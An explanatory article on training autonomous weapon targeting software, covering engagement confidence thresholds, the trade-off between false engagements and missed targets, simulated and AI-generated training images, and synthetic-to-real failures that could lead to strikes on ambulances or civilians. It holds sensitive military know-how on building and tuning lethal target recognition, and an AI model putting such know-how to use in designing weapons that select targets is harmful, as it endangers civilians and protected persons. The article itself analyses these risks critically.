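# Training autonomous targeting software in simulation and setting confidence thresholds for engagement

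## What happens when a weapon's software recognises a target?

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. People still build and launch it, and they specify the area it should search and the kind of object it should look for. Its software then identifies whether an object in front of the sensor is of that kind. In newer designs that work from camera images, a machine-learning model does this and gives each identification a number between 0 and 1. The weapon may attack only if the number passes a limit that someone set before launch. The model learns from example images, but armies have few labelled images of enemy vehicles under battle conditions, so developers can produce part of the training set in a simulator. It is then uncertain whether the model and the limit will still work on a real battlefield where civilians are present.

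No treaty defines "autonomous weapon". The definition above is close to the one the United States Department of Defense uses. States have argued over such weapons for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. TechRadar's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* noted that the text the convention's parties agreed on 5 September 2026 is non-binding.

Many drones that newspapers call autonomous fall outside the definition, because a person picks the target and software only follows it in the last seconds. The American and German company Auterion sells such software. According to the technology news site The Decoder, a drone that carries it can attack a tank that the pilot marked beforehand, even after jamming has cut the radio link. Auterion's chief executive, Lorenz Meier, claimed that these drones hit every time in their first deployments in Ukraine,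 compared with 20 to 40 percent for manually flown drones that lost their connection. He did not expect the perfect score to last. Even if the figures are right, a "hit" here means that the drone reached the marked object, so striking a bus that the pilot had marked by mistake would also count.

Auterion's *Swarm Forge Program* (2026), a company announcement, describes a similar division of labour in a live-fire test in Florida. One operator commanded three strike drones against three separate targets. The operator assigned the objectives and authorised lethal force, while software handled navigation and the final approach.

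A practical way to tell the two kinds of weapon apart is by what happens if the operator does nothing after launch. In Florida, the strike would not have happened without authorisation, whereas an autonomous weapon attacks unless somebody stops it.

### The Swedish demonstration

An example of the second kind flew over a snow-covered test range at Karlskoga, Sweden, in January 2026. The small drone found several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle (which clears obstacles and mines for advancing troops) as the most valuable, flew to it and dropped an explosive. The drone came from the Affordable Loitering Modular Ammunition programme of BAE Systems Bofors, a Swedish arms maker. A loitering munition is a drone that searches an area for a target and then strikes it. Scaleout Systems supplied the recognition software. Researchers at Uppsala University founded the company in 2018 to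 run machine learning on commercial trucks, and it turned to defence after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022.

People set the mission and its parameters beforehand, including the kind of vehicle to engage, and one of them pressed a button to start the system. A pilot stood by with a working connection throughout and could have intervened, as TecnoAndroid's *Scaleout Systems* also reported, but did not. Software on the drone did everything from the button press to the explosion. It detected objects, identified them, estimated their positions, ranked them and flew to the highest-ranked one. Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano* put the search at about 200 seconds and the whole mission at under 320, so a pilot who doubted the ranking would have had roughly two minutes at most to intervene.

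This was a demonstration, and at the time of its report, Tom's Hardware knew of no procurement order or deployment in battle. TechRadar pointed out that BAE Systems Bofors' release doesn't mention the strike. The press accounts don't give the number of objects the software misidentified or missed. One successful strike shows that the sequence can run from start to finish on a small aircraft, but it provides almost no evidence of how often the sequence would end at the wrong vehicle.

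### From camera image to attack

Scaleout's *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026) describes how such a system works internally. The article may concern a different flight, since Tom's Hardware treats the two as separate and the article's target types are missile-launcher, command and radar vehicles, not engineering vehicles. The recognition chain the article describes is still a common one.

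The weapon's sensor, in this case a camera, delivers a stream of still frames. A detector, a neural network trained to find certain kinds of object, draws a box around every region of each frame that resembles one of them. Each box gets a class label, such as "radar vehicle", and a confidence score, a number between 0 and 1 that the model attaches to its classification. A score of 0.9 can be taken to mean that the model is right nine times in ten only if the scores have been checked against results and found to match them, a property called calibration.

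The software then has to choose among its detections. Scaleout's system uses a weighted formula to rank detections that differ in class, number of sightings and confidence. Scaleout's *Sovereign Edge AI Infrastructure* adds that the choice depends on "mission requirements", so the ranking reflects human preferences through weights that people set before the flight. But the ranking doesn't establish that any detection is correct. If a drone sees only three farm vehicles and mistakes them for launchers, the formula will still rank them.

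The software therefore needs another step that can output "none of these". That step is a check against the engagement threshold, the confidence score above which the weapon may attack. Below the threshold, the software abstains, meaning it holds fire or refers the case to a person. Scaleout mentions a related threshold: after losing sight of its target, the drone resumed the pursuit only if the new detection scored high enough. The company gives no value for that threshold and describes no separate one for releasing the explosive.

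A camera sees the same object many times, and the score changes from frame to frame as the angle and light change. If one high score is enough, each frame gives a wrong object another chance to pass. Rules that require several agreeing sightings reduce this problem but do not remove it, because a vehicle that looks like a launcher in one frame tends to look like one in the next.

Scaleout built its modules so that they can also run separately, which lets a drone search and report without starting an approach. The company expects customers to choose the level of autonomy that suits the mission and the rules of engagement. The same recognition model can run in an unarmed scout, in a weapon that waits for an operator's permission, or in an autonomous weapon, which is the only one of the three where a wrong label leads directly to an attack.

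### Target profiles and the rule of distinction

The weapon's software compares sensor data with a target profile, which is a description of what the weapon may attack. In the Swedish case, the profile was a class of vehicle as seen by a camera from the air. A profile can only include things the sensor can detect, such as shape, heat or a radio signal, but whether a target is lawful depends on other criteria.

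The rule of distinction obliges the parties to an armed conflict to distinguish at all times between civilians and combatants and between civilian objects and military objectives, and to direct attacks only against combatants and military objectives. It stands in the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions of 1977, and as customary law it also binds states that never joined the protocol. The persons and objects it protects, together with related rules, include:

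- civilians, unless and for as long as they take a direct part in the fighting;
- medical and religious personnel, hospitals and ambulances;
- soldiers who are surrendering, who are prisoners, or whom wounds or sickness have put out of the fight;
- homes, schools, places of worship and other civilian objects, so long as nobody turns them to military use;
- cultural property, relief workers, and the food and water supplies that a population needs to survive.

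The law also has rules for an attacker who is in doubt about which side of the line a person or object falls on.

Several of these protections depend on what people are doing or who they are, which an image may not show. An armoured engineering vehicle looks the same from above whether its crew is clearing a path for an assault or has just decided to surrender. Civilian mine-clearance teams also drive armoured machines that could pass for military ones. Engineers use "discrimination" to mean telling intended targets from everything else. A model may be excellent at this, in the sense that it nearly always picks out the vehicles in its profile, while the weapon still attacks someone the law protects. A test that compares the model's labels with the true vehicle types would not count that attack as an error.

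### The two kinds of error

Such a test registers two kinds of error. A false engagement is an attack on something that is not an intended target. A missed target is an intended target that the software fails to recognise or declines to attack. The consequences are very different. A false engagement can kill a family in a van. A missed target may waste a flight, or it may let a launcher survive and fire an hour later, so a commander cannot treat misses as harmless.

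The engagement threshold ties the two together. Suppose that the weapon attacks whenever the score is above a threshold *t*. The false engagement rate is then the share of non-targets that score above *t*, and the miss rate is the share of intended targets that score at or below it. Raising *t* can only take objects out of the group that the weapon attacks. Some of them will be ambulances and tractors, which is the purpose, and some will be real targets seen through haze or half behind a wall. So the first rate can only fall or stay put, and the second can only rise or stay put. With invented numbers, for a weapon that meets 100 intended targets and 100 other vehicles:

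| Engagement threshold | False engagements (of 100 other vehicles) | Missed targets (of 100 intended targets) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 20 | 5 |
| 0.80 | 6 | 20 |
| 0.95 | 1 | 45 |

Moving down the table protects more of the other vehicles but loses nearly half the intended targets. No value of *t* does well on both counts, because the scores of the two groups overlap. A high threshold also doesn't help when the model is confidently wrong. If a school bus scores 0.97, all three thresholds in the table allow the attack. Lowering the threshold, meanwhile, cannot recover a target that the detector never drew a box around.

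Both rates can fall together only if the model separates the two groups better. A sharper sensor or a closer look may help. If the model learns from examples, its performance also depends heavily on those examples.

### From radar homing to learned images

Older autonomous weapons recognised targets without machine learning. Israel's Harpy, a loitering munition in service since the 1990s, counts as autonomous because it can detect and attack radar emitters whose locations nobody knew at launch. A working radar sends out pulses at particular frequencies and in particular patterns. Engineers can write these down as an explicit profile, and the software compares incoming signals with it. A radar signal doesn't show who is standing next to the antenna, but a specialist can at least read the profile and argue about what else might match it.

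A parked truck sends out no such signature. Its image changes with distance, angle, season, mud, shadow and camouflage, and nobody has written a list of pixel values that identifies a missile launcher in all these conditions. During the 2010s, neural networks became better than hand-written rules at this kind of task. Developers show the network a large number of labelled images, and after each batch an algorithm adjusts the network's internal weights so that the right answer scores a little higher. The network ends up using whatever features separated the training images, without an engineer ever specifying them. If most of the launchers in those images stood on snow, the network may partly rely on the snow to recognise a launcher.

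The training data therefore define the target, as the written profile did for Harpy, and gaps in the data become gaps in what the weapon can recognise. A detector has no label for things outside its list of classes. If "ambulance" is not on the list, the software will pass over an ambulance only if it gives it a low score on every listed class. Whether that happens depends on how many ambulances, or things like them, the training data included as examples of what not to pick.

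The people who build these systems are fairly open about how much the models depend on their training data. Andreas Hellander, Scaleout's chief executive, told reporters that a model trained in a desert will not work well in a city, according to TecnoAndroid. In Uppsala University's *Uppsala innovation in cyber security to help NATO* (2025), he warned that models without updates risk losing their relevance when users need them most. His company sells a way to update models, so he has a reason to stress this. Scaleout also reported that low contrast and heavy fog "challenged our object detection models" during its arctic test. That admission is harder to discount because a seller gains nothing by making it.

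Scaleout's remedy is federated learning, in which each unit trains the model on what its own sensors record and shares only the changed weights, not the footage. The company says new versions can then go out to whole swarms "without manual intervention". This may well keep recognition up to date, but the threshold may have been set by examining an older model's scores, and a threshold of 0.9 may not be equally strict on the new one.

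Federated learning also needs units that have already encountered the target and recorded it. A recognition model needs thousands of varied examples of each object, and armies are reluctant to share the footage they have, as Defence Blog's *Sweden and France make AI that learns itself in combat* explains. There may be only a handful of photographs of a new enemy vehicle, or none from the air. Scaleout has therefore partnered with AI Verse, a French company that generates synthetic data, meaning computer-generated images, to train models on both real and synthetic images.

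## How is simulation used to teach the software?

Simulation gives developers labelled images of things that they cannot photograph often enough. A program uses a three-dimensional model of a vehicle to produce pictures of it from any angle and in any light. Nobody has to label these pictures by hand, because the program itself placed the vehicle in them. Training then proceeds as it does with photographs. However, developers have to add the unplanned details that a photograph would capture anyway, such as mud on the wheels or a farm truck parked behind the vehicle.

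### Why photographs run short

Julian Berndt, a data scientist at the Danish defence software company Systematic, had only 420 hand-labelled images of military vehicles to train a detector with. He explained that such vehicles are sensitive and hard to photograph from every angle and distance and in every kind of weather. Photographing a single type of tank once in every combination of 36 directions, five distances, four kinds of weather, four seasons and three paint schemes would take 8,640 images.

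Even a large set of older images may represent a familiar vehicle poorly once an army upgrades, repaints or camouflages it, or takes it somewhere new. *On the use of simulated data for target recognition and mission planning* (Heslinga, Fokkinga and colleagues, 2024) makes this point. The paper comes from TNO, the Dutch organisation for applied research, which has published much of the open work in this field.

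Usable photographs of protected people and objects near fighting are probably scarcer still. The internet has many photographs of ambulances, but most show a clean vehicle on a city street, taken from ground level. A drone would see an ambulance from above, perhaps dusty or with a wall hiding its markings. A surrender may take up only a few seconds in months of recordings. Even if an army has the footage, someone has to find those seconds, and whoever labels them must know what was happening.

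### How developers make the data

Rendering works much as it does in computer games. In *The effect of simulation variety*, Eker, Heslinga and colleagues at TNO (2023) placed vehicle models against panoramic photographs. Each photograph wraps around the scene like the inside of a large sphere and includes a light source, usually placed where the sun stood. A virtual camera then takes the picture. The team could vary the background (100 panoramas), the distance (10 to 100 metres), and the vehicle's heading, tilt, subtype, paint and configuration. Berndt's program also tilts each vehicle to match the slope beneath it.

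Radar needs a different kind of simulator. Synthetic aperture radar sends pulses from a moving aircraft or satellite and combines the echoes into an image, which works at night and through cloud. *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data* (Camus, Houssay and colleagues, 2025) used two programs to simulate these images. Salsa traces rays as they bounce between the vehicle and the ground, and adds up the returns. MOCEM finds the plates and corners of the vehicle that dominate the echo and calculates each one's contribution from a formula. Both then add the blur and noise of a particular radar. Developers can vary the viewing angle, materials, ground and sensor. Each program simplifies the physics differently, and the team, from the French company Scalian and the French defence ministry, expected the two sets of errors to partly offset each other. Models trained on both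 sets of images were almost 88 percent accurate on real radar images of ten vehicle types.

Generative models can make images without a hand-built scene. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it step by step to leave an image that fits a text description. *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues, 2026) describes models that create a complete scene, models that insert a vehicle into an existing picture, and models that translate one kind of picture into another. It is easy to change the weather, light and surroundings through the text, but much harder to control the exact shape of a vehicle.

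Developers usually train the software by reinforcement learning. In a simulated mission, the software chooses an action, such as flying closer, attacking or turning away. The simulator calculates the consequences, and a scoring rule turns them into points. Over many runs, an algorithm makes the choices that led to high scores more likely. The designer can vary the terrain, the weather, sensor faults, and the number and behaviour of the people on the ground.

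TNO's work on simulated missions concerns planning rather than weapons. Heslinga and colleagues simulated troops clearing a village house by house and used the runs to train a model that predicts how long the rest of the operation will take. They compared the simulation with records of an exercise in a Dutch training village, where 96 soldiers and vehicles fought with lasers for 20 hours. Simulators whose soldiers moved more like the real ones tended to yield better predictions, although the correlation was fairly weak. The simulated village held two opposing forces but no residents, so software that learned to attack there could not lose points for hitting one.

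### Domain randomisation

Domain randomisation means varying the simulated images so widely that real images amount to one more variation, so the simulated ones need not be realistic. In the French radar work, every image got a new random resolution, background, noise level and vehicle position on each pass through the training set, and lost some of the vehicle's brightest points. A network cannot rely on features that keep changing, so it has to use what stays the same, which is mostly the vehicle's shape. For example, if launchers appear on a hundred different backgrounds, snow no longer helps the network recognise one.

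Ruis, Liezenga and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Object Detector Training on Synthetic Data*, found that transformers, a newer type of network, suit simulated training images. Transformers respond more to shape and less to surface texture than older designs do, and renderers easily get texture wrong.

To find out which variations matter, Eker and colleagues trained a detector for four quite different vehicles on 800 varied renderings of each. They then reduced one kind of variation at a time, for instance from 100 backgrounds to four or from all horizontal viewing angles to four, and tested each resulting detector on real photographs. Every reduction lowered performance, which is good evidence that variety helps. But it also means the developers found no variation they could safely leave out, and developers can't test variations they haven't thought of.

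The effect of rough ground on radar images is easy to overlook in a simulation. Radar waves bounce between a vehicle and the ground, so the same tank gives a different echo on rough soil than on smooth soil. Camus, Monteux and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models*, found that accuracy can drop by more than 4 percent if the training images leave out this effect. They could add rougher ground to the simulator because they knew to check for the effect.

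### What the model learns about everything else

A model learns to distinguish its targets from whatever else is in the training set. If the other examples are trees and empty fields, the easiest way to make few errors is to give every vehicle a high score, including ambulances. Adding civilian cars and vans forces the model to use finer features. It might rely on caterpillar tracks, in which case it would also give excavators a high score.

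TNO's sonar research, which involved no weapon, shows how much depends on the choice of non-targets. Heslinga and colleagues report an experiment in which the targets were air-filled steel spheres in the water and the non-targets were granite spheres on the seabed. A classifier that does well on this task can tell steel and air from granite, but the experiment included no wrecks, whales or divers, so it doesn't show how the classifier would score them. In another experiment, on finding unexploded ordnance, the non-targets were several hundred echoes from real recordings of the seabed. Such recordings contain clutter that nobody would have thought to simulate, but only the kinds present at the recording site.

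Both French radar papers state that training sets should include "potential confusing objects". The ten-vehicle test they used cannot show whether a model has learned from such objects, because every test image shows one of the ten types, so one of the model's possible answers is always correct. One of the ten is a bulldozer, but the test includes it as a type to recognise, not as an object the software should avoid targeting.

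One advantage of simulation is that designers can include protected objects, such as ambulances, without waiting for footage of real ones in battle. However, the network may learn the wrong distinction, as in the example of the launchers photographed on snow. If the tanks are detailed models from a defence ministry and the ambulances are crude free downloads, the network may tell them apart by level of detail. It would then perform very well in simulation but might classify a real ambulance as a tank because real ambulances are also detailed.

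Penalties are the designer's other means of control. Training minimises a total penalty, and a designer can make errors on non-targets count for more. Take a group of images that look alike to the network, of which a share *p* show real targets. With the logarithmic penalty that most classifiers use, and with errors on non-targets weighted *w* times as heavily, the score that minimises the total is

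score = *p* / (*p* + *w*(1 − *p*)).

Suppose that 90 percent of the images in the group show launchers and 10 percent show tanker lorries. With equal weights (*w* = 1), the network learns to give them all a score of 0.90. With *w* = 10, the score falls to 0.47, and the weapon will probably not fire. Adding ten times as many tanker lorries to the simulation has the same effect as a tenfold weight. A developer who chooses the mix of objects in a simulated training set therefore also decides how readily the software gives high scores, even if unintentionally.

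A heavier penalty also lowers the confidence for real launchers in the group to 0.47, so the weapon misses them. Multiplying the penalty on ambulance errors by ten has no effect if the training set contains no ambulances. Similarly, if the designer of a simulated mission awards points only for destroyed targets, the software loses no points for hitting an ambulance.

### How much simulated images helped at TNO

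The clearest measurements come from Heslinga, Eker and colleagues (2024), in *Combining simulated data, foundation models, and few real samples*. They trained detectors to recognise 15 types of military vehicle, including several similar tanks and howitzers. The simulated set held 12,000 renderings, 800 for each type. The real set held 959 photographs from the internet, and the team kept 449 of these for the final test and used at most 24 per type for training. The detectors ran on photographs and did not control a weapon.

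The team tested two detectors: Mask R-CNN, an established design, and Grounding DINO, a larger model already trained on a vast general collection of images. The team scored them by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and rises when a detector finds more of the vehicles, names them correctly, raises fewer false alarms and draws its boxes accurately.

| Real photographs per vehicle type | Mask R-CNN, real only | Mask R-CNN, real and simulated | Grounding DINO, real only | Grounding DINO, real and simulated |
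|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 33.8 | – | 33.7 |
| 2 | 27.2 | 55.9 | 23.7 | 52.9 |
| 8 | 55.4 | 69.1 | 64.0 | 80.2 |
| 24 | 72.2 | 76.2 | 85.6 | 90.1 |

The detector trained only on simulated images performed poorly, and the team judged it insufficient for meaningful deployment. The same approach had done much better in their earlier work, scoring 76 with four dissimilar vehicles. Telling similar vehicles apart depends on small details that the renderings seem to have lacked.

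Adding two photographs per type, 30 in all, raised Mask R-CNN's score from 33.8 to 55.9, about what it reached with eight photographs per type and no simulation. So for this detector, at this point in the table, 12,000 renderings replaced about 90 photographs. They replaced fewer for Grounding DINO. For both detectors, 24 photographs per type without simulation beat eight per type with it. A developer who can get more real images should probably do so before improving the simulator, but that may not be possible for an enemy vehicle.

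The averages conceal poor results for some vehicle types. With two photographs per type, Mask R-CNN recognised 3 percent of the Leopard tanks. Simulation raised this to 26 percent, which still left about three in four unrecognised. The results also depended on which two photographs the team used, since each pair favoured different vehicle types.

It is less clear why the photographs helped so much. The team thinks they supplied details that the renderings lacked, but they also came from the same web collection as the test photographs, so some of the gain may come from matching the style of the test. When Heslinga and colleagues plotted the features computed by a network trained on both kinds of image, the real and simulated vehicles still formed separate groups. The network had apparently not learned to represent the two kinds of image in the same way, though it still performed well.

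All 15 types are military. The test photographs were of those types, not a sample of what a drone would see over a town, so a score of 90 is very weak evidence of how the software would handle vans and ambulances.

### Images from a model that has seen eight photographs

Rendering requires a good 3D model. The Dutch defence ministry supplied the models TNO used, but there may be none for a new enemy vehicle. *Class-specific diffusion models improve military object detection in a low-data domain* (Fokkinga, van Woerden and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a generative model could be used instead. The study used the same 15 vehicle types and test photographs, and again involved no weapon.

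The researchers started from FLUX, a general text-to-image diffusion model that can draw a convincing armoured vehicle but does not reliably draw a particular type. For each type, they trained a small add-on to FLUX on either eight or 24 photographs. A language model wrote varied scene descriptions, and FLUX turned them into 150 images per type. Another program drew the boxes around the vehicles. Each image was labelled according to the add-on that produced it, so every image from the Boxer add-on was labelled as a Boxer, a German-Dutch armoured vehicle. This saves labour, but if an image shows a vehicle with the wrong number of wheels, the detector learns that mistake.

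The team then trained a third detector, RF-DETR, on different mixtures. The scores below are again mean average precision, in a lenient version where a box counts as correct if it overlaps the true one by at least half.

| Training images | 8 photographs per type | 24 photographs per type |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 62.9 | 83.1 |
| Generated images only | 48.8 | 57.7 |
| Photographs and generated images | 70.9 | 85.9 |
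| Photographs and 3D renderings | 77.8 | 87.9 |
| All three | 79.1 | 88.4 |

The renderings alone scored 26.6. The generated images alone did worse than the eight photographs used to train FLUX on the Boxer, which is understandable because FLUX had no other information about the vehicle. Combining the generated images with the photographs raised the score by eight points, probably because FLUX could add light, dust and scenery from its general training. Renderings added almost 15 points, likely because a 3D model includes the sides of the vehicle that nobody photographed.

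FLUX also tended not to follow instructions about viewpoint, and often drew a frontal view when the description called for a partly hidden vehicle at an angle. The team therefore gave it outlines taken from the 3D renderings to follow. With eight photographs, this raised the score of the three-way mixture from 79.1 to 82.7. With 24, it made little difference. Fokkinga and colleagues suggest this is because the test photographs are mostly close-ups, so FLUX's frontal close-ups already suited the test and a wider range of angles did not help. The methods might rank differently for a camera that looks down from a drone. The outlines also bring back the need for a 3D model, which generated images were supposed to remove.

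Developers of other unarmed systems mix synthetic and real data in a similar way. At the German Aerospace Center, Lenhard, Weinmann and Koch combined a large synthetic set with a small share of real images to detect drones in front of trees (*Performance Optimization of YOLO-FEDER FusionNet for Robust Drone Detection*, 2025). The share of drones that their system missed fell by up to 39.1 percentage points, but they also changed the network, so the real images can account for only part of the improvement.

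Some methods use real images to make simulated ones look more real. According to Camus and colleagues, a common version of this for radar images fails on vehicle types that are missing from the real images, which are the types for which developers most need simulation.

### A million pictures of ten vehicles

Developers can generate simulated images quickly, but adding more of them doesn't always make a model much more accurate. In a 2026 study, Camus and colleagues produced 21,600 radar images in under ten minutes on one consumer graphics card, and 648,000 in under four hours. The larger set shows each of the 21,600 views on 30 different ground surfaces. Models trained on the smaller set were right 86 percent of the time on real images, and those trained on the larger set were right 87 percent of the time.

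Both sets used a single 3D model for each of the ten vehicle types, and this limits what more images can add. If the model of a truck has its wheels slightly too far apart, every picture of it repeats the error. A small calculation shows the effect. Suppose that a developer wants to learn the average appearance of a group of vehicles from *n* pictures of *k* different vehicle models. Let ρ be the share of the variation that all pictures of the same model have in common, and 1 − ρ the share that changes from picture to picture. If the total variance is 1, the variance of the average is

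ρ/*k* + (1 − ρ)/*n*.

With *n* independent pictures, it would be 1/*n*. If ρ is only 0.1 and there are a million pictures of ten models, the first term is 0.01 and the second is less than a millionth, so the average is about as precise as one from 100 independent pictures. Another million pictures of the same models would change almost nothing. But 10,000 pictures of 100 models would give an average about as precise as one from 900 independent pictures.

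The 100 is not a literal count, because training a network differs from taking an average, and many views of one vehicle do teach the network about angles and light. But the Dutch results also suggest that variety matters. Heslinga and colleagues made a second set of 12,000 renderings with only four backgrounds, four viewing directions and one paint texture. Mask R-CNN scored 19.2 when trained only on this set, compared with 33.8 for the varied set of the same size. The number of simulated images therefore means little unless the developer also gives the number of different vehicles, places and conditions in them.

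### Half a million hours of footage from Ukraine

The war in Ukraine has produced far more real images than any exercise could. Hale (2026) reported in *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage'* that the American data-labelling company Enabled Intelligence plans to use 500,000 hours of drone footage from the war to train models for drone swarms that select targets autonomously. At 25 frames a second, that footage contains 45 billion images.

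The footage has real mud and smoke, damaged vehicles, improvised armour and the defects of cheap cameras, all of which simulators lack. It probably also shows civilians and ambulances near fighting, the examples developers find hardest to get. But the calculation about ten vehicles applies here too. A drone that circles one tree line for 20 minutes records 30,000 frames of much the same scene, so the number of separate places, days and vehicles matters far more than the number of hours.

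Unlike simulated images, the footage also comes without labels. If people labelled only one frame in every ten seconds and spent 30 seconds on each, they would need 1.5 million hours. Software can do some of the labelling, but it will be least reliable on unusual objects, where the footage is most valuable. Some objects may be impossible to label correctly, since a video of a van doesn't show whether it carried ammunition or wounded people. If a developer simply labelled whatever the drone's pilot attacked as a target, the model would learn the pilots' mistakes along with their skill.

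The footage also comes from one war, so a model trained on it may become very good at recognising those armies' vehicles in that landscape. For a different enemy in a desert, a simulator could be the better source, because developers can change the vehicles and background in an afternoon. The Dutch results suggest that a developer with access to both sources would do best to mix them.

### Updating models in the field

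Armies can also keep training a model after deploying it. *Synthetic and federated training* (Thomas, 2026) describes growing interest in learning on the battlefield as militaries try to keep up with new threats. Federated learning, which Scaleout sells, combines the model weights that each unit has updated. The standard method is to average them, with each unit counting in proportion to its number of images.

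Such an average favours what is common. Suppose 20 units hold 500 images each, and 50 of one unit's images show a new kind of field ambulance. Those 50 are only 0.5 percent of all the images, and the data from the other 19 units pulls the shared model towards what those units saw. Somebody has to notice the ambulance and give it extra weight, but under federated learning the footage stays with the unit, so the people who run the central model may never see it.

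Labels are also a problem here, because soldiers have little time to draw boxes on images. The software could use its own confident detections as labels, but if it confidently mistook a tractor for a launcher, that tractor would become a training example of a launcher, and the next version would make the same mistake with more confidence. A one-way weapon's recordings survive only if it sends them by radio before it explodes, so the update will lack those from flights whose transmissions were jammed, which may well have been the difficult ones.

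Simulation can fill some of these gaps. TNO ran the sonar experiment with steel and granite spheres entirely in simulation, and Heslinga and colleagues report that the classifiers did worst in waters that were new to them. The classifiers improved after further training on simulated targets that the team inserted into the new surroundings. On land, a developer could likewise record the terrain and insert vehicles, ambulances and refugee columns before any real vehicle appears there. Before using the same simulator to check the updated model, somebody must show that the simulator is a suitable test. *The validation of simulation for testing deep learning-based object recognition* (Fokkinga, te Hofsté and colleagues, 2024) addresses this problem.

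## What goes wrong when the battlefield differs from the simulation?

A model trained on simulated images usually makes more mistakes on real ones, a problem called the synthetic-to-real gap. The gap is one result of distribution shift, which is any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. Distribution shift can also affect models trained on real photographs. For example, a model trained only on photographs taken in summer is unprepared for snow.

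A weapon's targeting software misses real launchers if they don't look like the simulated ones. If a real ambulance shares more features with the simulated launchers than with the simulated ambulances, the weapon may attack it. Researchers have studied missed and mislabelled targets far more often than attacks on ambulances, because their test sets contain hardly any protected objects.

### How large is the gap?

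In the TNO experiments with unarmed camera software, Fokkinga and colleagues trained one detector on renderings alone and another on 24 photographs of each vehicle type. When tested on real photographs, the first scored less than a third as high as the second. Part of that difference is probably due to the difference in visual style between renderings and photographs.

In 2025, Camus and colleagues measured how much the choice of radar simulator affects accuracy. They gave two simulators, MOCEM and Salsa, the same ten vehicle models with the same surface materials, and trained networks on each set of images by the same method. They then tested the networks on 3,203 real images from MSTAR, a public American collection. Networks trained on MOCEM's images were right 80.6 percent of the time, those trained on Salsa's 86.4 percent, and those trained on both sets 87.9 percent. The gap of nearly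 six points between the two simulators came from differences in how they simplified the physics. Yet the team found it hard to tell the simulated images from the real ones by eye, which suggests that visual realism is a poor test of a simulator.

At 87.9 percent accuracy, the networks mislabelled about 390 of the 3,203 images. The team trained no network on real images for comparison, so the study doesn't show how many of those errors came from training on simulated ones. Some may be unavoidable, since a vehicle can be almost impossible to recognise from certain angles. The team also reports similar results in a trial on other vehicles and another radar, in which the people who made the training images never saw the test images. This makes it less likely that they had tuned their method to MSTAR.

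Other radar researchers have reported higher scores on an easier test. The US Air Force Research Laboratory released the SAMPLE image collection in 2019. It contains 1,345 pairs of images, according to *IRASNet* (2024), a paper on radar recognition. Each pair shows the same type of vehicle from the same angle in one measured and one simulated image. Inkawhich and colleagues trained networks on the simulated images, and the networks scored almost 95 percent on the real ones.

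However, the laboratory had used detailed knowledge of the real vehicles to make the simulated ones match. The images also cover only headings from 10 to 80 degrees, which leaves out views from directly in front, behind or the side. *Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models* (Camus, Le Barbu and Monteux, 2022) also criticised the laboratory for shifting each real image until the vehicle sat exactly where it did in the matching simulated image, which is possible only for someone who already knows what the vehicle is. Under slightly less favourable conditions, accuracy fell to 66 percent. A developer preparing for an unfamiliar enemy vehicle will probably face conditions more like those.

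Hofmeijer and colleagues reviewed the research for TNO and FOI, the Swedish Defence Research Agency. They give no single figure for the gap between simulation and reality, but they report that a detector's results on familiar images are a poor guide to its results on unfamiliar ones. For example, DETR, a widely used family of detectors, does very well on familiar images and comparatively badly on unfamiliar ones. The reviewers also found several studies in which adding variety to the simulated images helped more than making them more realistic. They doubt that anyone can close the gap completely, because no developer can foresee every variation.

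### Wrong surfaces, light and sensors

A renderer calculates how light falls on a surface from a description of the material. Real surfaces also have dust, rust, dents and old paint, so simulated images tend to vary less in their fine detail than real ones. Hofmeijer and colleagues describe a method that adds random variation of this kind during training and improves results on real images.

If every ambulance in the simulator is clean and white and every army lorry is dull green, a network may learn to tell them apart by colour. An ambulance that has driven through mud for a week, seen at dusk with its markings covered, has a lorry's shape and roughly an army lorry's colour, so the network may mistake it for one. The designer can fix this fairly easily by rendering dirty ambulances at dusk, but has to anticipate the problem first.

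Sensors are harder to imitate, as research on driverless cars shows. A lidar measures distances with laser pulses and also records how strongly each pulse returns. *Synth It Like KITTI* (2025) reports that adding simulated return strength to the training data made a car detector worse on real recordings, although it had helped most in earlier tests. The detector had apparently learned a pattern that the simulator produces and a real lidar does not. Training on simulated cars without window panes worked better, presumably because much of the laser light passes through glass. Further training on 400 real frames almost closed the gap.

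Real data doesn't always help as quickly as it did in TNO's work, where the first few photographs brought the largest gain. *How Real is CARLAs Dynamic Vision Sensor?* (2025) tested detectors for event cameras, which record only changes in brightness, again on civilian traffic. Detectors trained only on simulated data did poorly on real traffic, and performance rose almost in a straight line with the share of real data in the training set.

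If simulated heat images are sharper than those from a weapon's real camera, the targeting software could miss the one feature that identifies a civilian vehicle. For example, a network might learn from simulated images to recognise a bus by its row of windows. If the real camera blurs the bright engine into the pixels around it, the windows may disappear, leaving a large warm box that could be mistaken for an armoured carrier.

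### Unfamiliar angles and weather

Camus and colleagues trained their networks on views from 16, 17 and 18 degrees above the horizontal and tested them at 15 degrees, so every test view was close to one in the training set. A drone that searches from a distance and then dives may go from a shallow viewing angle to a steep one within seconds. From directly above, a bus and a missile launcher with its tube lowered both look like long rectangles. A similar change, from a slanting to a nearly vertical view, contributed to the failure of a US Air Force targeting test.

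Simulators can easily produce steep views, but these views only help if the vehicle model has an accurate roof, which photographs from the ground don't show.

Snow, fog and rain remove some features from an image and add others. Project Maven is an American military programme that uses machine learning to find objects in drone and satellite images. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that soldiers correctly identified tanks 84 percent of the time, while Maven's software did so about 60 percent of the time, and less than 30 percent in snow. Maven assisted human analysts and did not attack anything by itself. Models have changed a great deal since then, so these figures do not indicate how well current software works.

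Snow can cause the software to miss a tank. It can also cover the red cross on the roof of a field hospital, leaving only large tents with military lorries parked nearby. If every hospital in the training images had a visible cross, the model may treat the missing cross as evidence that the site is an army camp.

### Objects missing from the training set

If one of the French radar networks is shown an eleventh type of vehicle, it still labels the vehicle as one of the ten types on its list. In many classifiers, the scores for the listed types must add up to 1, so a high score may mean only that the object resembles one type more than the others. For example, a food convoy's lorry with a crane on its back may get a high score as a launcher because the launcher is the only listed type with a long raised arm.

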